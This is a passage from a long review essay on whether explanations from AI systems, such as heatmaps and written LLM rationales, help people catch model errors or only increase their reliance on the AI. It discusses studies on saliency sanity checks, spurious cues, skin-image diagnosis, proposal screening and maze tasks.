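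Results were mixed for Integrated Gradients and a simpler method, which both multiply a measure of each pixel's influence by the pixel's brightness. The bird was still visible in their heatmaps after several layers had been randomized, but a similarity score that distinguished positive from negative values fell to about zero almost at once.

A network with two input pixels shows why a heatmap can still highlight a digit when the network's weights are random. Suppose the output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the brightness of the pixels and *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the weights. The gradient is (*w*₁, *w*₂), so it changes whenever the weights do. Multiplying the gradient by brightness gives (*w*₁*x*₁, *w*₂*x*₂). If the first pixel is black background (0) and the second is part of a white digit (1), weights of 5 and 2 give a heatmap of (0, 2), and random weights of −3 and −1 give (0,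 −1). A display that shows only the size of each value would highlight the digit both times, because the background pixel's value is 0 whatever the weights are.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness. The program is not trained and does not recognise objects, yet its output looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps. A bird's edges are mostly on the bird, so a picture that marks only edges will still satisfy a viewer who expects the network to rely on the bird.

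In another test, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* shuffled the labels on a set of training images, so that a picture of a 0 might be labelled 7. A network can memorise such labels but learns nothing that helps with new images. The Guided Backpropagation heatmap for a 0 still highlighted most of the digit.

Later work has changed how researchers interpret these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the task. When an image contains only one object, an accurate heatmap and an outline of the object may look much the same. The paper used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided Backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object, and its heatmaps for the trained network looked different from those for a random network. Its failure in 2018 may therefore be partly due to the images in that test.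 *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) was closer to the original findings. In its tests, the methods that left the gradients unmodified all responded to random weights.

Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, reports that heatmaps from a new image classifier changed considerably when its weights were randomised. A useful heatmap must change in this way, but the change doesn't show that a heatmap is useful, because patches of random colour would change too. Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative maps can easily score well on tests of this kind.

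### Searching for a fault nobody has mentioned

A network can also be wrong because it relies on a spurious cue, which is something in the training data that goes with the right answer but has no real connection to it. One network trained to detect hip fractures relied partly on which scanner had taken the image. A good heatmap ought to expose such a cue, but the developer usually does not know about it in advance, so finding it depends on noticing something odd.

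In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added cues to images and trained networks to rely on them. In one set of hand X-rays, they put a hospital's tag on every image of a child who had not reached puberty. They called a network faulty if adding the cue to other images changed its answer to the category paired with that cue more than 85% of the time.

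When the tag was present, heatmaps from the faulty network highlighted it, but heatmaps from a sound network that did not use the tag tended to highlight it too. Someone looking for a fault could therefore easily find one that did not exist. None of the methods reliably revealed a blurred background, even to someone who knew to look for it. When the images contained no tag, the heatmaps of faulty and sound networks differed somewhat, but a developer with only the faulty network could not make this comparison.

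They also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a model before. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. The table shows the median ratings for participants who saw no explanation, a heatmap, scores for how much the network relied on chosen concepts, or the training images that had most influenced the answer.

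| | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants without a warning never clearly rejected a faulty classifier, and the paper concludes that the explanations were ineffective. The results in its table are slightly more favourable to the explanations. Among these participants, those who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty classifier one point below the sound one, while those without explanations rated the two the same. The training images seem to have lowered ratings of both classifiers. Even so, a rating of 3 would not stop anyone from using a faulty system, and only people who saw concept scores and knew what to look for rated it lower than that.

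An earlier demonstration had a more encouraging result. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They showed its answers to 27 students who had studied machine learning. Ten trusted the classifier before seeing explanations and three did afterwards, while the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Nobody had told the students about the snow, but it was easy to see and name. A slight blur, or a tag missing from the images on display, is much harder to discover from explanations.

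Heatmaps may also contain information that people cannot see. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) measured how well explanations could distinguish faulty networks from sound ones, and found that they often carried a good deal of information about the fault that people would not notice. A program that compares many explanations might therefore find faults that a person looking at a few would miss.

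### How data scientists read charts of a model

People who build models for a living also find reasons for what an explanation shows. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using tools that chart how each factor affects a model's predictions, and surveyed another 197. The 11 worked with a model that predicted whether people had high incomes, and the researchers had put faults in its data. For instance, they had changed the ages of some high earners to 38, the average age, which made the chart jump at 38 as though turning 38 made a high income more likely.

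One participant noticed the jump and could not explain it, but accepted it because the chart showed it so clearly. Others used the charts to confirm that a model was ready for use without examining its faults. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts meant. Kaur and colleagues concluded that data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools. Eleven people are too few to show how common such mistakes are, and they were working with someone else's data, where an odd result might have an explanation they did not know. But the survey suggests that more than a few people misunderstood the charts.

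Unexplained numbers can have a similar effect. In *The Who in XAI* (2024), Ehsan and colleagues showed explanations from a simulated robot to people with and without a background in AI. One kind of explanation consisted only of numbers the robot used to choose its next move. Both groups trusted these numbers more than they should have. People with a background in AI thought they could use the numbers to work out what the robot was doing. Those without one found the numbers hard to understand and took that as a sign of intelligence.

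### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also overestimate how well they understand ordinary objects. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). They asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. Participants then wrote out how some of these worked in as much detail as they could, and their ratings of their own understanding fell. Most people know what a zip does and looks like, and seem to mistake this for knowing how the teeth lock together.

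Rozenblit and Keil also tested other kinds of knowledge, because a difficult test might make anybody less confident. Ratings fell much less, or not at all, when people recounted the plot of a film or described how to do something, such as bake biscuits. People were more overconfident about a device when more of its parts were visible. A person looking at the parts can work out some of the mechanism on the spot, and may think they already knew it.

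An AI explanation shows only part of how a program works, but a reader who has learned something about one decision may think they understand the whole program. Suppose a lender's program shows that one applicant's income of $40,000 counted in her favour. A reader might conclude that such an income would count in any applicant's favour. But the same income could count against another applicant who has large debts, and the explanation of one decision does not show this.

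Chromik and colleagues tested this in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021) with 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online, none of them technical experts. Participants had to work out how a model behaved in general from explanations of its individual predictions. The explanations came from SHAP, which uses the averaging method described earlier. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers tested it. People who have only read an explanation should therefore be careful about claiming to understand the system. They could quickly check their understanding by trying to predict the system's answer to a new case.

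### Reasons with no content

Sometimes the mere presence of a reason seems to be enough to persuade people. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had an experimenter approach people at a university photocopier and ask to go first. Some heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, that the experimenter was in a rush, or an empty one, that the experimenter had to make copies, which is true of everybody at a photocopier.

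| | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small request | 60% agreed | 93% agreed | 94% agreed |
| Large request | 24% agreed | 24% agreed | 42% agreed |

A request counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more. The empty reason worked as well as the real one for small requests, but only the real reason helped with large ones. People apparently considered the content of the reason when agreeing would take more of their time. The groups for the small request had only about 15 people each, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

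Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested the same idea with software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. They gave 30 people a prototype app that recommended meals with no explanation, a real explanation, or a sentence that looked like an explanation but contained no information. The empty explanation led to about the same level of trust as the real one, but with about ten people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. It also measured trust rather than reliance, and choosing a meal is a minor decision. The photocopier results suggest that an empty explanation would be less persuasive for a decision about surgery or a mortgage, but the study did not test this.

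### When a sensible explanation seems to rule out bias

People also draw conclusions from what an explanation leaves out. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) asked participants to decide from short online biographies whether people were professors or teachers. An AI recommended an answer for each biography, and participants could override it. The researchers had trained two models on different vocabularies, so that one relied on words related to gender, such as "she", and the other on words related to the job. Some participants saw the words that had most affected the recommendation.

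ScienceBlog's *AI Decision Explanations May Not Improve Human Oversight, Study Finds* reports that people who saw job-related words in the AI's explanations often assumed that it had no gender bias. They overrode it 4.5 percentage points less often than people who saw gendered words. But a model that uses only job-related words can still be biased, because those words can correlate with gender. If women who are professors mention their students more often than men do, a model that treats "students" as a sign of a schoolteacher will misclassify more of the women, and its explanation will show only a reasonable-looking word.

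People who saw gendered words had good reason to be suspicious, but they did not know which recommendations were wrong. *When Should Humans Override AI?* (Gallaga) reports that their extra overrides were no more accurate than those of people who saw job-related words. Neither explanation made people more accurate than they were without one. The choice of words changed how often people accepted advice but did not improve their ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones.

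The total number of errors can stay the same while the people affected by them change. Schoeffer and colleagues found that explanations with job-related words led people to rely on the AI in ways that reinforced stereotypical errors, such as calling a female professor a teacher. A company that added these explanations to show that its hiring software was fair could therefore make its recruiters less likely to correct unfair recommendations. The difference of 4.5 points is modest, though, and the participants were judging strangers' biographies with little at stake, whereas a recruiter might be more careful or have less time.

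The problem is probably not limited to biographies. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) compares direct bias, based on a protected characteristic such as gender, with indirect bias, based on a proxy, which is another feature correlated with that characteristic. Explanations helped people notice direct bias but not indirect bias. Telling people about the correlation helped them recognise the unfairness, which suggests that they had missed it partly because they did not know about the correlation, and not only because they were unwilling to look for bias.

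### How people find real faults in the same way

Patterns in explanations have also led researchers to faults that nobody had planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin et al., 2019) examined a system that recognised objects in photographs. It recognised horses well, but its heatmaps often highlighted a lower corner of the picture, where there was no horse. The corner contained a line of text naming the photograph's source, which appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection. The system had learned to use this text as a sign of a horse.

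The researchers would have missed this if they had distrusted every pattern in a heatmap. Like a child's readiness to trust, a readiness to see patterns can be worth the mistakes it causes. Watts and colleagues give the example of someone in a forest who mistakes a moving branch for a snake, which is much less dangerous than mistaking a snake for a branch. A developer who investigates ten odd heatmaps and finds one real fault has probably used the time well.

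But the developer does have to investigate what the heatmap highlights. When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the text from a picture of a horse, the system no longer recognised the horse. When they added the text to a picture of a car, the system called the car a horse. These changes showed that the text affected the answer. The heatmap alone could not establish this, because heatmaps can also highlight text that a network ignores. The clinicians who used drawings had no test this quick, and many kept their beliefs even after other researchers had run slower tests.

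## How explanations change the acceptance of right and wrong advice

Most people who read an AI's explanation can only accept or reject its advice. Gagan Bansal and colleagues studied this choice in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), using an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. The AI's advice improved people's decisions, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Later experiments have measured acceptance of right and wrong advice with other tasks, other kinds of explanation and newer models.

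### An apparent gain at no cost

One recent result looks better for explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether used cars were reasonably priced or overpriced. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, specifications and advice from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model. Three car experts decided the right answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

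Explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations may therefore have helped people accept good advice and done no harm when the advice was bad.

Mishra and colleagues warn against this conclusion, and their figures support them. Acceptance of wrong advice rose from 60.0% to 62.3%, so the gap between the two acceptance rates grew by only 2.4 points, too little for the experiment to distinguish from no change. The experiment also measured responses to wrong advice less precisely, because only a quarter of the cases included wrong advice. Calculating roughly from the margin of error, acceptance of wrong advice could have risen by about 8 points or fallen by about 4. A rise as large as the one for right advice is well within that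 range.

### What lay people gain and lose

A larger experiment on skin images shows the differences between kinds of explanation more clearly. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 12 photographs each to 623 people with no medical background and asked whether each photograph showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). Participants judged every image both with and without the AI, which always classified 10 of the 12 correctly.

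Each participant saw one of four displays. The simplest gave only the AI's prediction and its confidence. The others added a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written rationale. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images, wrote the rationales, but a different program made the predictions. The rationales were therefore arguments for that program's answers, not records of how it reached them.

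The table shows how many percentage points each display added to people's accuracy, compared with their own judgement without the AI.

| | AI right | AI wrong | All 12 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The displays that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. Written rationales improved results by 4.8 points over the prediction alone when the AI was right, and lowered them by 6.5 points when it was wrong. They still had the best overall result because the AI was right so often.

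Suppose these effects don't depend on how often the AI is right. If it is right in a share *a* of cases, rationales and bare predictions would do equally well when *a* × 4.8 = (1 − *a*) × 6.5, which gives *a* = 6.5 ÷ 11.3, or about 58%. Rationales would be better above that accuracy and worse below it. The corresponding figure for Khanna and colleagues' medical students was about 44%.

By the same arithmetic, an AI with written rationales would have to be right about 61% of the time for these people to be more accurate than they would be without it, and an AI with bare predictions about 63%. At 60%, rationales would still beat bare predictions, but both would make people slightly less accurate than having no AI. These figures are only extrapolations. People might accept less advice if they noticed that the AI was often wrong, and a weaker AI would also make different mistakes.

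The data are compatible with rationales that made all advice more convincing but had little effect on how well people told right advice from wrong. The large losses in the table do not show that people got worse at this. Without help, participants were right 69.7% of the time. If they were equally accurate on all the images, they would already have agreed with about 70% of the AI's right answers, which left 30 points to gain when the AI was right and 70 to lose when it was wrong. On this assumption, rationales produced 44% of the possible gain and 30% of the possible loss, compared with 28% and 21% for bare predictions. The images that misled the AI may also have been harder for people, in which case they had less to lose and the percentages for losses would be higher.

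Written rationales persuaded people even when the rationales were poor. Three dermatologists rated how accurate and informative each explanation was. When the AI was right but its explanation was rated low quality, participants who saw written rationales did about 12 points better than those who saw heatmaps and 9 points better than those who saw similar images. The rationales helped in these cases because the AI was right, but the result suggests that people were not judging them by their quality.

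In one of the misleading cases, the AI classed an unusual but harmless mole as a melanoma. Its rationale cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves, which is a real warning sign for melanoma. Xu and colleagues found that the rationales rarely included made-up features and more often cited genuine criteria that the image met only partly or unclearly. Someone without training could see that the mole was uneven, but could not tell how uneven a harmless mole can be.

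There is moderate evidence that rationales did more harm than bare predictions. Their effects differed significantly when the AI was wrong (*p* = 0.035), but this was one of many comparisons in the study, and Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in overall performance between the four displays. Most of the improvement from AI help came from recognising harmless moles, but missing a melanoma is usually the worse mistake.

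### Whether expertise protects people

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians with an average of six years' experience. Wrong predictions had almost no effect on the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and can check the AI's reasons against their training, while a lay person uses the same reasons to form an opinion.

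This is plausible, but the two groups did different tasks. Lay people chose between two answers, while the physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for images that covered 34 conditions. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so bad advice could not lower their accuracy much. If a physician replaced one wrong diagnosis with another that the AI suggested, the accuracy figures would not change. The physicians' apparent resistance may therefore be partly due to the difficulty of the task.

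Xu and colleagues recruited 320 medical students to compare with physicians on the same task, and found that the students deferred to the AI more often. Participants counted as deferential if they gave no correct answers in the cases where the AI was wrong. But a physician who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get both of two such cases wrong, and so meet this definition, 78% of the time. The definition therefore counts some people as deferential only because they are bad at the task, and students would probably be worse at it than physicians.

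The same problem also affects the study's conclusion that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. Deferential lay people were 65.8% accurate before seeing the AI, compared with 72.5% for the others. Less skilled people may well depend more on advice, but they would be more likely to meet this definition of deferential even if they didn't.

Bare predictions helped physicians most, adding about 26 points to the accuracy of their first diagnosis. Written rationales added about 18, although the difference could be due to chance. However, physicians' confidence matched their accuracy much better with rationales than without AI (a correlation of 0.49 against 0.08), and this advantage persisted when the AI was wrong. Among lay people, wrong advice with a rationale made confidence a poorer match for accuracy. An explanation may therefore help a trained person recognise a doubtful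 diagnosis even if it does not lead them to the right one.

### Seeing the AI's answer first

Half of the participants in each group diagnosed an image before seeing the AI's answer. The others saw the AI's answer from the start, then reconsidered their diagnosis with it hidden. The second order might make people more dependent on the AI, because they see its answer before forming their own opinion.

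Final accuracy was about the same in both orders, for lay people and physicians. Seeing the AI first increased the share of people who met the definition of deferential. Among lay people, the increase averaged 8.4 percentage points but was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for other differences. Among physicians, the increase was largest with written rationales, at 19 percentage points.

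This experiment does not show that asking clinicians to make their own diagnosis first improves their final one, though it may still be sensible to ask. With eight combinations of display and order, each group had only about 19 physicians, so a difference of 19 points amounts to three or four people. Xu and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they call it clear evidence for asking for a diagnosis first. After *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026, Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* also overstated it by describing order as a weak point in physicians' resistance to bad advice.

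### Advice on matters of judgement

Unlike the diagnosis of a skin image, many decisions at work have no answer that everyone would accept. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a 2024 working paper, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues tested explanations in a real competition run by MIT Solve, which funds projects with social aims. In the study, 72 experts and 156 students screened 48 proposals on global health. Each person worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject each proposal, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

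GPT-4 applied five criteria, some concerning facts a screener could look for in the proposal and others requiring personal judgement. The table shows the percentage of proposals that people passed.

| GPT-4's recommendation | No AI | Recommendation only | With a rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 78.0% | 88.4% | 88.4% |
| Reject on factual criteria | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Reject on matters of judgement | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

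The rationale made a clear difference only in the last row, where it lowered the pass rate by a further 11.5 points. People working alone also disagreed with GPT-4 most in these cases. A screener can check a factual reason against the proposal, but an opinion about the proposal's quality is harder to disprove. Experts and students responded to the AI in much the same way, so the experts' experience did not obviously protect them.

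When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on factual criteria and gave a rationale, the more screeners clicked around the application, the more likely they were to overrule it. Lane and colleagues suggest that deeper engagement may reflect scepticism. It is hard to tell whether reading more made screeners disagree or whether those who already disagreed looked for support.

The results above measure how often people agreed with GPT-4, not how good their decisions were, so they show only that the rationales were effective at getting people to follow its recommendations. The working paper's title still suggests that rationales are an advantage, and a summary of the paper, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, went further and described them as "particularly effective".

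A later version by Lane and colleagues, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), has a different message. It also assesses the quality of decisions in the same experiment. People made better decisions with either form of AI help than alone. They complied more when recommendations came with rationales, but their decisions were no better than with bare recommendations. The paper also gives some evidence that rationales may lead people to reject unconventional proposals with high potential.

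The 2026 version seems to be less favourable again. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* quotes the researchers as finding that bare recommendations improve decision quality "whereas narrative explanations do not". That could mean that rationales add nothing to a bare recommendation, as in 2025, or that people with rationales do no better than people without AI. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, an article from a consulting firm, supports the second reading by reporting that adding a rationale removed the improvement, which would contradict the 2025 version. The safer conclusion, on which these accounts agree, is that rationales increased compliance without making decisions better than a bare recommendation did.

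According to Okoone, decisions were judged against the opinion of four experts. Rationales led people to pass fewer proposals that the experts would have rejected, but also to reject more that the experts wanted to keep. The balance between these mistakes may depend on how strict the AI is. Lane and colleagues had set GPT-4's threshold to reject more than half of the proposals, and it rejected 28 of the 48. Persuasive arguments from a strict adviser will tend to produce unnecessary rejections. Nobody yet knows which proposals would have succeeded, so agreement with four experts is an imperfect measure of quality, especially for unconventional ideas.

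MIT Solve has a practical reason to accept some of these mistakes. It received more than 2,900 applications in 2025, and its *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows Whitepaper* reports that an AI tool halved screening time without reducing the quality of evaluations. The whitepaper also warns that persuasive rationales could lead reviewers to dismiss promising but unusual ideas. An organisation could keep most of the time savings by showing reviewers only the recommendations, since the rationales take extra time to read and did not improve decisions in the experiment.

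### Wording designed to persuade

If explanations work by persuasion, a more persuasive one should have a larger effect. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues tested this with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Participants predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a certain level. They saw a short table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 67% to 76% of the time. Some also saw a neutral explanation, a persuasive one or an extremely persuasive one.

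People followed the AI more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone. More persuasive wording did not increase this effect, although the researchers had expected it to. Mildly persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect. With extreme explanations, reliance seemed to fall and people took longer to decide. Participants may have discounted the extreme explanations because they recognised the exaggerated and manipulative language as a sales pitch, a warning sign that ordinary, reasonable-sounding explanations lack.

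None of the explanations changed accuracy measurably. In an exploratory analysis of why, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the increase in reliance came from cases where the prediction was wrong. This would mean that explanations made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones, but the unchanged accuracy is weak evidence for that. If explanations raised acceptance of right and wrong predictions alike by 5 percentage points, and the AI was right 70% of the time, people would make only two more correct decisions in a hundred, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

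Besides wording, agreement between separate verdicts can make advice more convincing. Some participants in the used-car experiment saw two additional verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. This agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed.

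People seem to have treated the verdicts as two independent opinions, although both came from GPT-5.1. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them did not change what people accepted. Participants might have paid more attention to disagreement if feedback had let them learn whether it was a useful warning, but in this experiment it was not.

### Whether long experiments cause over-reliance

Almost all of these experiments ask people to make a series of decisions with the same AI. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), Zhang, Tong and colleagues argue that this may make people complacent. People who have seen several sensible answers in a row may stop checking, whereas someone who consults an AI once about an important decision might read its reasons carefully. They compared different designs experimentally and found signs that the usual one favours over-reliance, but they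 regarded this as a first step.

The objection applies more to the overall level of reliance than to the effect of explanations. Lay people in the skin experiment judged 12 images whichever display they saw, so session length alone cannot explain why those with written rationales lost 21.1 points to wrong advice and those with bare predictions lost 14.6. It could still contribute if tired people are especially willing to accept a fluent paragraph without thinking further. To test this, an experiment would have to vary both session length and the presence of explanations.

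These sessions were also fairly short, with 12 skin images, 16 cars or 20 predictions. Marusich and colleagues told participants after every decision whether they had been right, which regularly reminded them that the AI made mistakes, but explanations still increased reliance. Low stakes may be a bigger problem than the short sessions. Participants in the used-car experiment received £2.50 however well they did, and they didn't have to buy any of the cars.

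How much the repetition in these experiments matters depends on the use being studied. A lay person worried about a mole usually has one image to ask about and a strong reason to get it right, so judging 12 photographs of strangers' skin is a poor imitation of that situation. Someone screening applications for MIT Solve does judge one proposal after another, often quickly, so if repetition causes complacency in the laboratory, it probably does so in that job too.

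### How general the pattern is

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, suggest that explanations usually add little to overall performance. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, cited by Marusich and colleagues, found that AI help improved people's decisions but that adding explanations to the AI's predictions brought no further improvement. Most of the research it covered predates written rationales from language models, so its findings apply more to heatmaps and factor lists.

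Explanations can change what people accept even when their average effect on decision accuracy is near zero. A persuasive explanation leads to more correct decisions when the AI is usually right and fewer when it is usually wrong, so averaging experiments of both kinds can produce a small effect even if the explanation was equally persuasive in all of them. The average partly reflects researchers' choices, because they often set the AI's accuracy.

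Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) that, across 106 experiments, people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Recent results fit this pattern. Lay people classified 75.8% of the skin images correctly with AI help, compared with 69.7% on their own and 83.3% for the AI alone. In the used-car experiment, even the people who saw both explanations and separate verdicts were right only 66.9% of the time, while the AI was right 75% of the time.

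Participants in the used-car experiment would have made fewer mistakes by accepting everything the AI recommended. They rejected right advice more than twice as often as wrong advice, partly because the AI gave three times as much right advice as wrong. But organisations often keep a person in the process to correct the AI's mistakes, and a person who accepts everything cannot do that. For these organisations, the losses when the AI is wrong matter more than the average result, and neither meta-analysis measures those losses separately.

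## When people can use an explanation to catch an error

Suppose someone asks an AI whether 8,051 is a prime number, meaning one divisible only by 1 and itself. The AI answers no, because 8,051 is 83 × 97. Finding those factors by hand takes a lot of trial and error, but a single multiplication confirms them, and would also have exposed a wrong answer. Now suppose the AI is asked about 8,053 and correctly answers that it is prime. No short explanation would let an ordinary reader confirm this. They would have to try dividing 8,053 by 24 smaller primes, which is the work they wanted the AI to do.

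The computer scientists Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld generalize from this difference in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that explanations improve people's reliance on AI only when they let people verify that the answer is correct, as Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) report in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*. If they are right, an explanation helps people catch errors when checking it takes less effort than working out the answer, and many explanations fail because they save no effort.

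### Mazes with a highlighted path

The best experimental support comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), which reports five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find which of a maze's four possible exits connected to the start. A simulated AI, whose accuracy was usually 80%, suggested an exit. Some participants also saw a highlighted path from the start to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the mistake.

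The first experiment used small, medium and large mazes, with 10, 25 and 50 squares on each side. Highlighting the path made no clear difference in the small and medium mazes. In the large ones, it made people less likely to accept a wrong suggestion. An exploratory analysis found that it also made them more accurate overall, so they had not simply become more suspicious of every suggestion.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong. Suppose someone loses 10 points for a wrong answer. Accepting a suggestion that is wrong 20% of the time then loses them 2 points on average. If solving a small maze takes effort worth 1 point, people will solve it themselves whether or not the AI highlights a path. If solving a large maze takes effort worth 5 points, accepting the suggestion is better than solving it. But if they can check the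 suggestion by following a highlighted path, and this takes effort worth only 1 point, checking becomes the best choice. This is the earlier rule about when to check, with the extra option of working out the answer alone.

These numbers are invented, but the other experiments changed the actual effort and rewards in similar ways. One replaced the highlighted path with written directions for the same route, such as "left, up, right". These took much more effort to follow, and people who read them accepted wrong suggestions about as often as people with no explanation. In another, Vasconcelos and colleagues paid participants 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, and people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the pay was higher. They also tried a path that turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. In the last experiment, people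 put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to follow, and on explanations for harder mazes.

However, these explanations were unusually good. A path that crosses no walls proves that the exit is right, and the researchers drew a path through a wall for every wrong suggestion. Participants had also practised with the AI and learned after each practice maze whether their answer was right. So the experiments show that people will check an explanation when checking is easy and reliable, which is seldom true of AI explanations.

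### Tasks that are hard to solve and tasks that are hard to decide

Zhang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They asked 200 people to read short biographies and decide whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. An AI suggested an answer, and about half of the participants also saw highlights on the words that had counted most for and against it. The highlights made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions when the biography was easy. This benefit shrank as the biographies became harder and disappeared for the hardest ones.

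The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed without AI. If *a* is the share of people who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is 1 − (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when people divide evenly among the five professions. For the biographies the AI got wrong, scores ranged from 0.10, where 92% of people chose the most popular answer, to 0.66, where 47% did.

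The two results are compatible because the tasks were hard in different ways. A large maze takes more effort than a small one, but it has a definite answer, and a highlighted path reduces the search to following a line. The biographies all took about the same effort to read, but some were hard because more than one profession seemed plausible, and knowing which words influenced the AI does not show which one is correct.

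Suppose the AI calls a surgeon a professor and highlights the word "university". A reader who has already recognised the surgeon can see that many surgeons work at universities and that the AI has given the word too much weight. But the same word may persuade a reader who is torn between the two professions, because they would need the same knowledge to judge the explanation as to answer the question.

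The evidence for this pattern is weaker than that from the mazes. It rests on 14 biographies, mostly of middling difficulty, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between biographies. The change in the effect of explanations was statistically significant for how often people agreed with wrong suggestions (*p* = 0.039) but not for how often they found the right profession (*p* = 0.118). Zhang and colleagues found a benefit on easy biographies, where they had expected explanations to make no difference. Because they analysed only wrong suggestions, they could not tell whether the highlights also made people less likely to accept right ones.

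More information about a model can even make its errors harder to notice. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a simple model. Some participants saw how the model calculated its price, while others saw only the result. Although the calculation was a faithful explanation, those who saw it were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. Someone who knows roughly what apartments cost can spot an absurd price more easily without seeing the calculation.

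### Visual puzzles and logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, compared two tasks and found that explanations improved accuracy in only one. In the first task, 27 participants solved visual puzzles by choosing which of eight panels completed a pattern of shapes. They answered each puzzle three times: alone, after seeing an AI's answer, and after also seeing an explanation. The explanation was either a written rationale from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap for another model, DCNet.

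| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With an explanation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

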